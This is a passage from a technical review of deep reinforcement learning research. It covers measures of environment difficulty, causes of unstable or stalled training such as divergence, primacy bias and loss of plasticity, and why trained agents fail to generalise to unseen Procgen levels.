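SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none where both failed. Among environments that both algorithms in a pair solved, their sample complexities had a rank correlation of 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN. SQIRL typically needed about 1.4 times as many steps as PPO and about the same number as DQN.

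This is good evidence that random exploration, a neural network and a short lookahead are enough to solve many of these environments. It is weaker evidence that PPO and DQN work the same way, because an environment can be easy for different algorithms for different reasons. The comparison also favours SQIRL. Laidlaw and colleagues tried five search depths, k, in every environment and looked for the smallest number of episodes, m, that worked with each, but they tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. SQIRL's sample complexity also leaves out the samples used in that search.

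The two studies also show that a single difficulty score for each environment can't explain why adding randomness hurts one algorithm and not the other. DQN solved 22 more environments than PPO in the study without sticky actions, but 20 fewer in the study with them. The studies' somewhat different settings may account for part of this reversal.

Laidlaw and colleagues also ran their algorithms on full-length Atari games, which have too many states for anyone to calculate the effective horizon. In seven deterministic games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two and only one of them in three others. In six games with the usual random elements, SQIRL beat both in three and lost to both in two. Algorithms with a short lookahead can therefore compete in long games too, although these tests can't measure the games' effective horizons.

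### How far to trust the BRIDGE results

The correlations cover only the environments that an algorithm solved. They measure how well a bound distinguishes an environment that takes 100,000 steps from one that takes two million, but not how well it ranks the 60 environments that PPO failed to solve. AUROC and accuracy include failures, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose each accuracy cut-off using the same environments they measured accuracy on, so the accuracy figures will be somewhat too high. The bias is probably small with one cut-off and 155 environments, and AUROC avoids it because it needs no cut-off.

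A more serious concern is that Laidlaw and colleagues discovered the property behind the effective horizon by studying BRIDGE, then tested the effective horizon on BRIDGE. The sticky-action environments are variations on the same games. The 155 environments also aren't fully independent, since some differ only in their time limit or Procgen level. A good result on Pong with 20 steps makes a good result on Pong with 30 steps more likely, so the effective sample size is smaller than 155.

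The selection also favours short episodes. As the Freeway example showed, a slightly longer time limit can sharply raise the calculated bound on the effective horizon. BRIDGE can't show whether games with episodes of thousands of steps are as hard for PPO as such a jump would suggest.

The main obstacle to using the effective horizon in practice is that calculating it requires the full table of states, rewards and transitions. Anyone who has that table can calculate an optimal policy directly, without deep RL. The effective horizon can help explain why training succeeded or failed in a small environment, but engineers can't yet use it to decide whether to start an expensive training run in a large one.

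### The same environment in pictures and in numbers

Conserva and colleagues independently tested difficulty measures using Pharos, a library of adjustable environments they built. It contains simple grids, icy grids with holes (*Frozen Lake*), and imitations of Freeway and Breakout with up to millions of states. The agent can receive the state either as an image or as a *vector*, a list of numbers such as the coordinates of each object. The underlying states, rewards and rules are the same either way.

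They used two older measures of difficulty, among others. The *diameter* is the average number of steps an agent needs to travel by the best route between the two states that are farthest apart. The other measure is the sum of the reciprocals of the return lost by each wrong action. An action that loses 0.1 adds 10 to the sum and one that loses 0.5 adds 2, because smaller losses are harder to detect. Conserva and Rauber had already built a benchmark, Colosseum (2022), around measures of this kind, but it was limited to small environments.

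Neither measure was designed for random exploration. Both make the 20-position combination lock look easy, although a random policy almost never opens it. An agent that knows the way can get from any state to any other within 40 steps, even if it must first wait for the episode to end. Each of the 60 wrong actions loses the full reward of 1, so the reciprocals of these losses add up to only 60.

Conserva and colleagues trained DQN in many versions of their environments and fitted formulas to predict its regret, or lost return, during training. The formulas used the diameter, the reciprocal losses, the "effective horizon" and the type of environment. A single formula for all the results, which also included the form of observation, explained 9% of the variance in regret. Separate formulas explained about 30% for agents that received images and 60% for agents that received vectors.

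The overall figure understates the measures' value because images increased DQN's regret in the simple grids but reduced it in Freeway and Breakout. A formula with a single adjustment for images averages these opposite effects, which largely cancel out. Fitting a separate formula to each type of environment raised the explained variance to 65% overall and to 96% for Frozen Lake, but these figures overstate the measures' value. Conserva and colleagues list only 12 DQN results for Frozen Lake, and a formula with four meaningless predictors would on average explain about 36% of the variance in 12 results.

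The study also doesn't refute Laidlaw and colleagues' theory. It may not have tested their measure, since Conserva and colleagues don't define "effective horizon" or explain how they calculated it, and they cite Laidlaw and colleagues only for the BRIDGE benchmark. In other work, the term often means 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which discounted rewards still matter. Even if Conserva and colleagues used the measure based on GORP, they tested it together with other measures, and against regret instead of the number of steps needed to find an optimal policy.

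The direct comparison of image and vector observations is more convincing than the formulas. In one 4 × 4 grid, DQN averaged a return of 1.00 with vectors and 0.10 with images. In one version of Breakout, it scored 34 with vectors and 50 with images. Any measure calculated from the table of states has the same value for both forms of observation, so it can't predict these differences. This problem could not show up in BRIDGE, which has only one form of observation for each environment.

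Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in the effective horizon, which ignores generalisation between similar states. How well a network generalises depends partly on its input. They argue that their measure still predicts deep RL's performance well, which is true within BRIDGE.

### Judging a task by random networks

GORP also can't try every action in robotic environments, because a motor can apply any force within a range. Laidlaw and colleagues leave such environments as an open question. Two alternatives avoid listing states or actions. For both, researchers create thousands of neural networks with random weights, run each for many episodes without training it, and study the returns.

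*Policy information capacity* (PIC) measures how much the choice of network determines the return R:

$$\text{PIC} = \mathcal{H}(R) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\mathcal{H}(R \mid \theta)\right].$$

Here θ stands for a network's weights, and ℋ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If half of all random networks always win and the other half always lose, knowing which network is playing removes all uncertainty about the return, so PIC is high (one bit). If every network wins half its episodes by luck, knowing the network doesn't make the return any less uncertain, so PIC is 0. A high PIC should mean that the task is easy, because a policy's weights have a large effect on its return. *Policy-optimal information capacity* (POIC) replaces the return with a variable for whether the agent behaved optimally.

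*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested both measures on three simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. One arm had a single 1-metre link, another had a single 1.65-metre link, and the third had two links totalling 1.65 metres. Control theory suggests that extra joints make an arm harder to control and that a longer link magnifies errors in the joint's angle. With *dense* rewards, the agent lost more reward the further it was from the target. With *sparse* rewards, it lost 1 at every step unless it was within 5 centimetres of the target.

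Training confirmed the expected order. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, learned fastest with the short single link and slowest with two links. With two links and sparse rewards, it failed until Nkhumise and colleagues added a technique that also learns from missed targets. PIC and POIC should therefore fall from the top of each column to the bottom:

| Arm | PIC, dense | POIC × 1,000, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC × 1,000, sparse |
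|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | 4.01 | 2.63 | 0.085 | 1.96 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.15 | 4.11 | 0.071 | 1.20 |
| Two links | 4.20 | 0.73 | 0.046 | 0.95 |

Both measures rank the tasks correctly by difficulty when rewards are sparse. With dense rewards, PIC completely reverses the order, and POIC wrongly ranks the longer single link as easier than the shorter one. POIC also rates the two-link task as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although SAC needed extra help to solve the sparse version.

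Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that random weights rarely produce a good policy, so both measures mainly describe bad policies. They also point out that one cannot learn from untrained networks how an agent improves by exploring.

The way PIC was calculated may also be at fault. Nkhumise and colleagues sorted returns into 100,000 bins but ran each network for only 500 episodes. Those episodes can fill at most 500 bins, so the estimated entropy for one network can't exceed ln 500, or about 6.2. The pooled returns of all 10,000 networks can have an entropy of up to ln 100,000, or about 11.5. If dense returns were spread evenly over the bins, the estimated PIC would be about 5.3 even if the weights had no effect. Sparse returns can take only 51 different values, so this problem has little effect on them, which is consistent with PIC ranking the sparse tasks correctly.

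The tests show that neither PIC nor POIC is safe to rely on without checking it on tasks of known difficulty. They involve only three arms, too few to tell how often the measures fail in general.

### Incoherence

An agent can also choose badly because it misjudges its own future behaviour. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) illustrates this with a mountain race. A ridge path leads to a fork where one branch reaches the finish quickly and the other ends in a chasm. A forest path always reaches the finish, but so slowly that it counts as a success only three-quarters of the time.

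If the agent expects to choose at random at the fork, the ridge offers a 1/2 chance of success and the forest 3/4. An agent that picks each path in proportion to these chances takes the forest 60% of the time. But the same agent would never choose the chasm at the fork, so the ridge would always lead to success. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch *incoherence*. They measure it by how much the policy's action probabilities would change if the agent took its own later choices into account.

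This closely resembles the mistake that random play causes in the tree with an early reward of 3/4. Karwowski and Douglas argue that deep RL tends to succeed where an agent would pick the same action whether it planned for random future choices or for its own. In their tests on 140 randomly generated environments with 4 to 122 states, incoherence had a correlation of 0.395 with how often the best action under random play differed from the optimal one. Its correlation with an estimate of the effective horizon was 0.244 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.39).

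Those correlations correspond to only about 16% and 6% of the variance. The experiment also compares measures with one another and includes no deep RL runs, so it can't show whether incoherence predicts training success.

Incoherence may be more useful for monitoring an agent during training. When Karwowski and Douglas repeatedly retrained policies on their own successful behaviour, return rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98 within each environment. But their theory implies that this kind of retraining raises return in every round and eventually removes incoherence. A harder test would be whether incoherence rises before a training run fails.

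### Difficulty by design

Researchers can also build environments that are difficult for one known reason, rather than measure the difficulty of existing games. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduces *bsuite*, a set of small experiments that each test a particular ability, most of them over a range of sizes. Running DQN on the whole suite cost less than $6.

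One experiment, *deep sea*, tests exploration. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid and moves down one row per step, choosing left or right. Every move to the right carries a small penalty, but an agent that goes right at every step earns a reward of 1. Osband and colleagues tested grids of 10 to 50 rows, with a penalty per move of 0.01 divided by the number of rows. Only Bootstrapped DQN, a version of DQN designed for efficient exploration, performed well on the larger grids, while ordinary DQN and A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, did not.

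The effective horizon correctly rates this environment as hard for random exploration. With 50 rows, each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.0002. If the agent plans 43 such moves and plays the last seven at random, the expected reward is 1/128, or 0.0078, which is less than the penalty of 0.0086. Planning 44 moves raises the expected reward to 1/64, or 0.0156, against a penalty of 0.0088. The agent must therefore search at least 44 of the 50 steps before the expected reward for going right exceeds the penalty.

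Another bsuite experiment, *memory length*, is hard for a reason that the effective horizon doesn't measure. The agent sees a signal only at the first step and must choose the matching action at the last step; nothing it does in between matters. If the state includes the signal, one step of lookahead is enough, however long the episode. But the agent has to remember the signal. DQN learned nothing when the episode was longer than one step, because its network had no memory. A2C, which used a network with memory, did well on episodes of up to 30 steps, then fell abruptly to chance on longer ones, because its training procedure carried errors back through only 30 steps.

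## Why does training with neural networks become unstable or stall?

Difficulty measures based only on the environment don't account for failures caused by training the network. Value estimates can grow far beyond any possible return, and a network trained for a long time can lose the ability to learn from new data. Either problem can occur even in an environment that is easy to explore.

### The deadly triad

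Value estimates can diverge, meaning grow without limit, when an algorithm combines function approximation, bootstrapping and *off-policy* learning, which is learning about one policy from data collected by another. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook calls this combination the *deadly triad*. DQN uses all three. Its learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of always taking the best action, but learns from a memory of older and partly random behaviour.

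Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a two-state example from 1997. The first state leads to the second, which usually leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. A single weight w determines both estimates: w for the first state and 2w for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If the algorithm updates only that state, with a step size of 0.1, each update gives

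$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1.8w - w) = 1.08w.$$

Raising the estimate also raises its target, so the estimate never catches up. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its original size.

Removing any part of the triad prevents this:

- With a table instead of a shared weight, the second state's value stays fixed. The first state's estimate approaches 0.9 times that value and stops.
- Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return of 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9.
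- With on-policy data, the algorithm updates the second state several times for every update of the first. Each of these extra updates multiplies w by 0.96, so two of them are enough to cancel the growth (1.08 × 0.96² ≈ 0.995).

### How often deep Q-learning diverges

Van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 versions of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called any estimate beyond that limit *soft divergence*.

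No run diverged without limit. But 61% of runs with basic Q-learning, which has no target network (the frozen copy that DQN uses to compute targets), showed soft divergence. Estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100. Each part of the triad affected how often this happened:

| Change to basic Q-learning | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap after 10 steps instead of 1 | 94% | 21% |
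| Use larger networks | 53% | 67% |
| Replay surprising transitions more often | 52% | 77% |

Bootstrapping after 10 steps means adding up 10 real rewards before relying on an estimate. Replaying surprising transitions more often makes the training data less like the agent's experience, and so more off-policy. The result for network size was unexpected because van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted that larger networks would behave more like tables.

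Runs with soft divergence generally scored worse, but some agents played well with value estimates of around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Larger networks also scored higher despite diverging more often. The runs lasted only 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length, so divergence later in training remains possible.

### Overestimation and target networks

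Q-learning is also biased toward overestimating values because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose four actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is +1 unless all four are too low, which happens one time in 16, so the highest estimate averages 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875, although the true maximum is 0. Bootstrapping passes this error back to earlier states, where taking another maximum adds to it.

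*Double Q-learning* uses one network to choose the best action and another to evaluate it. If their errors were independent, the average in this example would be 0. In DQN the second network is the target network, whose errors resemble those of the current network, so the method only partly corrects the overestimation.

Double Q-learning in this form both reduces overestimation and keeps the target still. To separate the two effects, van Hasselt and colleagues had the frozen copy choose the action and the current network evaluate it, which still reduces overestimation but lets the target move with every update. Soft divergence fell from 61% to 33% of runs with this reversed version and to about 10% with ordinary double Q-learning, so both effects matter.

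Target networks slow divergence but don't always prevent it. In the two-state example, w moves towards 1.8 times its frozen value and stops there until the next refresh. With a refresh every 100 updates, w grows 1.8-fold between refreshes instead of 2,200-fold, but it still grows without limit.

### Primacy bias

Updating the network many times for each step of interaction makes more use of scarce data, but it can severely impair an agent's learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training the SAC algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot. After collecting 100 data points, they updated the networks 100,000 times and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered almost a million steps later. They attributed this to a *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning.

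Another SAC agent, trained with nine updates per step, performed poorly, but a new network that started with that agent's stored data learned quickly, so the data were not the problem. Nikishin and colleagues therefore proposed *resets*, which periodically give some or all of the network new random weights while keeping the data. Resets raised the interquartile mean score from 0.38 to 0.48 for SPR on Atari 100k, and from 501 to 656 for SAC on a set of robot tasks. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps.

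Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the first experiment on a simpler task and found a different cause. The value estimates had diverged even for actions in the stored data, whose values a merely overfitted network would have predicted well. Most agents could still learn after the excessive updates, but they first spent a long time unlearning the inflated values, and some got stuck.

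Hussing and colleagues traced the divergence largely to actions the agent had never tried. SAC's targets include the estimated values of such actions, and the agent has no data to correct them. When the researchers kept the policy close to the stored actions, the estimates diverged much less. The optimiser, Adam, probably worsened the divergence because it carries momentum from earlier updates into later ones. Much of the primacy bias therefore appears to result from the deadly triad.

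One remedy was to divide the feature vector entering the network's last layer by its length, so that only the last layer could make the values large. Agents then began learning immediately, even after 100,000 early updates. On a set of robot tasks, this method with eight updates per step performed about as well as resets with 32 updates per step.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also stop learning when there are no value estimates to diverge. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks. In each task, it had to distinguish two types of object, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The tasks did not get harder. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did either little better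 than a linear model or worse, depending on the step size. This decline in the ability to learn new tasks is called *loss of plasticity*, and it differs from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old tasks.

In a second test, a network learned to recognise 100 types of object, with five new types added at a time. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

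Reinforcement learning is especially prone to unstable or stalled training because the agent's data change whenever its policy does. Dohare and colleagues trained PPO to make a simulated ant walk and changed the floor's friction every two million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its return rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

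Most of the network's units had become *dormant*, meaning almost inactive. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, its gradient is also zero, so ordinary training can't revive it. *SingularClip* (2026) describes other mechanisms, including that Adam's running averages may reflect old data and that growing weights can make each update smaller relative to the weights.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets only the least useful units. It measures usefulness by multiplying a unit's typical output by the size of its outgoing weights. Each replacement starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network has learned. The algorithm then waits a set number of updates before it can reset that unit again. In a layer of 512 units, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation, combined with a small amount of *L2 regularisation*,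 which pulls weights towards zero, kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps.

These experiments may overstate how quickly plasticity declines in practice. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can keep their plasticity if tasks change gradually instead of abruptly. But abrupt changes can't fully explain the ant's collapse under constant friction, where the environment never changed.

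### Why clipping doesn't stop PPO from collapsing

PPO's clipping rule is meant to prevent large, harmful changes to the policy. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied why clipping fails to prevent collapses like the ant's. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, making more passes over each batch of data so that any collapse would happen sooner. Performance collapsed in three of the Atari games and three of the robot tasks. In the collapsed networks, nearly all units in the last hidden layer were inactive, so the agent chose actions with the same, almost uniform probabilities in every state.

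Clipping limits how far an update based on one state can change the policy in that state, but not how far it can change the policy in other states. Suppose only one unit is still active, with an output of 1 in state X and 3 in state Y, and the same action is good in both. The action's probability starts at 0.5 in each state, and 20% clipping stops updates from a state once the probability there reaches 0.6. State Y reaches 0.6 first, but updates from state X continue to raise the probability in both states. By the time it reaches 0.6 in X, it is 0.77 in Y. In a healthy network, different states activate different units, so an update based on one state has less effect on the others.

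Moalla and colleagues then penalised changes in the inputs to the network's units from one policy to the next. This kept more units active and prevented collapse in Phoenix and NameThisGame, the two Atari games where they tested it most closely. However, they found a clear link between poor features and failed clipping only near collapse.

### Normalisation and a proof of convergence

Normalisation can remove the instability in the two-state example. The states have features of 1 and 2, and dividing each feature by its own length turns both into 1. Each update then multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.99, so w shrinks towards the correct value of 0.

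Networks have many features, and dividing by length is not always enough. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves what else is needed. *Temporal-difference* (TD) learning is the general term for learning values by bootstrapping. The paper studies *LayerNorm*, which subtracts the average from a layer's outputs and then divides by their spread.

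Their proof asks whether the average update brings the weights closer to a *fixed point*, where the average update is zero. For the last layer, take any direction v in which its weights might be wrong. Let x be the resulting error in the current state's value, and y the error in the next state's. The error shrinks if the average of γxy − x² is negative. In the original two-state example, y = 2x and γ = 0.9, so the expression equals 0.8x² and the error grows. LayerNorm keeps the length of the features at or below 1, so y can't exceed the length of v. It follows that

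$$\gamma xy - x^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2 y^2}{4} \le \frac{\gamma^2}{4}\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 0.245‖v‖². L2 regularisation slightly stronger than this makes the total negative. The network's non-linearity adds another term, but this shrinks as the layer gets wider. TD learning therefore converges above some finite width, even with off-policy data and no target network.

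The theorem has several conditions:

- The step sizes must shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
- The weights must stay within fixed limits, and the activation functions must be smooth, which excludes ReLU.
- The data must come from a fixed distribution, or from a process that settles down to one. In practice, the distribution changes as the policy improves.
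- The network must be wide enough, but the theorem doesn't give the required width.

Gallici and colleagues note that even when these conditions hold, the fixed point may not be the true Q-function. L2 regularisation also pulls the estimates towards zero. The theorem therefore rules out divergence but doesn't guarantee a good policy.

The experiments in "Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning" suggest that LayerNorm contributes more to stability than L2 regularisation does. In Baird's counterexample, a small environment designed to make TD learning diverge, LayerNorm provided most of the stability and L2 regularisation made little difference on its own. None of the paper's other environments needed L2 regularisation. The paper also introduces PQN, a version of Q-learning with normalisation but no target network or large memory of past data. PQN reached human level in 40 of 57 Atari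 games and fell short mainly in those that are hard to explore, a problem that better stability can't fix.

Whether normalisation helps depends on its type. *BatchNorm*, which normalises each unit's output across a batch of examples, could worsen PQN's Atari scores when applied throughout the network. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation increased loss of plasticity in their image tasks. This may be because weights can grow during training. Multiplying the weights before a normalised layer by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient 10 times smaller, and *SingularClip* describes how such growth can slow learning until it stalls.

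### Resets and classification losses

Resets can fix several problems at once, so they are useful even when nobody knows why training stalled. They can also help diagnose the cause. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that resets greatly improved large dense networks but not large sparse ones, which had most of their connections removed. The sparse networks also had fewer dormant units and healthier gradients, so they had probably lost little plasticity for a reset to restore.

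A network trained with a *classification loss* divides the possible values into ranges and predicts a probability for each, as C51 does, instead of predicting one number. With the usual squared error, a target that is 1,000 too high produces a gradient 1,000 times larger than one that is 1 too high. With a classification loss, the gradient for each output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it always lies between −1 and 1. This limits the damage from a single bad target, but the network will still learn the wrong values if its targets are consistently wrong.

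C51's lead over DQN in Korkmaz's comparison isn't a clean test of this loss, because C51 also learns the whole distribution of returns.

### Which internal signs warn of collapse?

The clearest warning sign is a value estimate that exceeds the largest possible return and so must be wrong. Training can still recover after this happens, as it did in many of van Hasselt and colleagues' runs.

Some signs appear before performance falls. *AltNet* (2025) reports that SAC's weights grew and more of its units became dormant while its returns still looked stable. Other signs are less reliable. In Moalla and colleagues' experiments, the inputs to the last hidden layer's units grew throughout training in all ten tasks, but performance collapsed in only six of them within the length of the runs.

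PPO's probabilities moved far beyond the clipping limits only around the time of collapse, too late to warn of it. The network's ability to fit new targets also deteriorated sharply around then. The *feature rank*, roughly the number of independent patterns in the last hidden layer, usually declined before the policy collapsed, but in the separate network that estimates values, it often fell only after performance had fallen.

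Dormant units can be misleading, because an agent can learn well with most of its units inactive. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, trained agents whose first layers kept their random starting weights. In earlier experiments, such agents reached expert level at Pong with only 3 to 8 of the next layer's 64 units active, although training took much longer than usual. The images had a large constant background, which left many units either always on or always off. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every image, 59 to 63 units were active, up from 3 to 6, and the agents learned far faster.

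Having more active units didn't always help. In Breakout, a much lower learning rate for that layer left 36 to 46 units active instead of 9 to 26, but the agents scored lower. The lower rate may have slowed learning, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of dormant units. *PRIME* (2026), a study of agents controlling drones, found that two methods had almost the same share of dormant units, but the returns of one dropped abruptly. A third method had a higher feature rank than PRIME but not a better policy.

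Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, proved that a network can have a high feature rank and still be completely unable to learn. In a simple example, a network responds differently to each of 98 inputs out of 100, but no unit responds to the other two, so its feature rank is 98. If the next task is to change the outputs for those two inputs, every gradient is zero and the network learns nothing.

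They proposed a measure that uses the gradient on the new task:

$$\text{optimisation readiness} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{L} \times \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + V}.$$

Here g is the average gradient, L is the current loss and V is the variance of the gradient between small batches. The measure is high when the gradient is large relative to the loss and consistent across batches. Wang and colleagues saved networks at many points in training and tested how often each measure correctly predicted which of two saved networks would improve more after one update, where guessing would be right half the time.

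| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Scrambled digits | Scrambled clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 99% | 91% | 97% |
| Feature rank | 70% | 86% | 89% |
| Share of active units | 67% | 35% | 53% |

On the clothing images, the squared size of the gradient alone was 96.5% accurate, so most of the advantage comes simply from using gradients. Evidence from reinforcement learning also supports using gradients, but it is weaker. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that gradients vanish in the deeper networks whose performance collapses, but this finding doesn't show which happens first. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) reports that resetting units with low activity can fail to restore learning, and proposes choosing which units to reset by the size of their gradients instead.

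Wang and colleagues tested small networks on supervised tasks, where the correct answers were known in advance, whereas an agent's future targets depend on data it hasn't yet collected. Their predictions of improvement covered the next 1 to 100 updates, but the ant's collapse came only after millions of steps.

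## Why do trained agents fail when conditions change?

An agent can learn its task in stable training and still fail in situations that training never included. In the three-cell corridor, "always go right" and "go towards the goal" both earn the full return of 1, so training there cannot favour one over the other. Only the second still works if the exit and the goal swap places.

In a larger environment, the number of equally good policies is enormous. If an agent with four actions never visits 100 states during training, it could act in 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) different ways in those states without affecting its training return. The policy it learns depends on the network, the learning algorithm and chance.

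### How many training levels are enough?

The *generalisation gap* is an agent's average return on its training levels minus its average return on levels it hasn't seen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, partly to measure this gap. A program generates each game's levels, varying the layout, artwork and object positions, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on new ones from the same generator.

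Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, return on the training levels also rose once the set passed a certain size, even though a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set works as a curriculum, in which what the agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

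They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, much as Atari agents play the same game from the same start each time. Every episode began on the first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

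A gap can be misleading without a reference point, because it is also small when an agent plays badly everywhere. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compared trained agents with random play on the same levels. He trained PPO on 200 levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps and tested it on 100 unseen levels. He tested each network in two ways: by sampling actions from the network's probabilities, as in training, and by always taking the most probable action. These are the returns on unseen levels in four of the games:

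| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Heist, a maze game with locked doors, an agent receives a reward of 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise. After 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel, agents completed 69% of the training levels but only 30% of the unseen ones. Random play completed 32%. The extra training improved play on familiar levels but had no measurable benefit on new ones.

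Keshari trained his agents much less than Cobbe and colleagues did and left out a common step that rescales rewards, so his scores don't measure how well PPO can do on Procgen. His results still show that the way a researcher selects actions at test time can change the conclusion. In Miner, the same networks score five times as much as random play with one method and about half as much as random play with the other. Keshari examined the code of 11 earlier projects that tested agents on unseen levels and found no explicit choice between the two methods in nine of them.

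He suggests that an agent that always takes its most probable action may repeat a failing route, while random play would eventually reach the goal. His experiments don't show that this is the cause, and in Fruitbot, taking the most probable action worked better. But there is a theoretical reason why a policy that is optimal on the training levels can be too rigid for new ones.

### How limited training hides part of the state

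*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map, but it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better policy, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

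The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is a fully observed MDP. But a robot that has seen only a few maps can't be sure what a new one means, so the otters' location is hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that limited training turns a fully observed task into a partially observable one, which they call an *epistemic POMDP* ("epistemic" because what is missing is the agent's knowledge).

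To formalise this, they start with a probability distribution over the environments that the agent might face. The training data D rule out some of these and make others more or less likely. A test episode is then like drawing one environment M from the updated distribution without telling the agent which it is. The expected return of a policy π at test time is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\,J_M(\pi) \mid D\,\right],$$

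which is its average return over all the environments still possible, weighted by their probability. Ordinary training instead maximises return as if the training levels were the whole environment.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a guessing game in which the agent has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right. They trained DQN on this game, and it learned to give the same answer to the same picture every time. This is optimal for training pictures, whose labels it has learned. But if its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess again and again.

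Suppose the evidence makes a new picture a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, and the agent has at most 20 guesses. Three policies have very different expected costs:

- Always guessing "shirt" costs 20 whenever the picture is a coat, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Guessing "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat" costs 1 whenever the picture is a coat, so the expected cost is 0.2. This policy needs to remember the previous guess.
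- Without memory, the best policy is to guess at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. That means "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third, at an expected cost of about 0.8.

All three policies can perform equally well in training, where the agent is certain of every label. The problem doesn't arise in supervised learning because the model gets only one guess per picture, and the most probable label is always the best choice.

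Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of randomness in every situation can also perform arbitrarily badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each one. For example, a maze-solving agent should act decisively in mazes like those it knows and explore in unfamiliar ones.

"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" introduces LEEP, an algorithm that trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels. LEEP penalises each policy for disagreeing with a combined policy, which keeps any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. On unseen levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the game Maze, PPO's return on unseen levels fell during training until it was lower than that of the randomly initialised policy, while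 LEEP avoided this decline. These results support the paper's theory, but they don't show how much better an agent could do, because four policies only crudely approximate the full set of environments consistent with the training data.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

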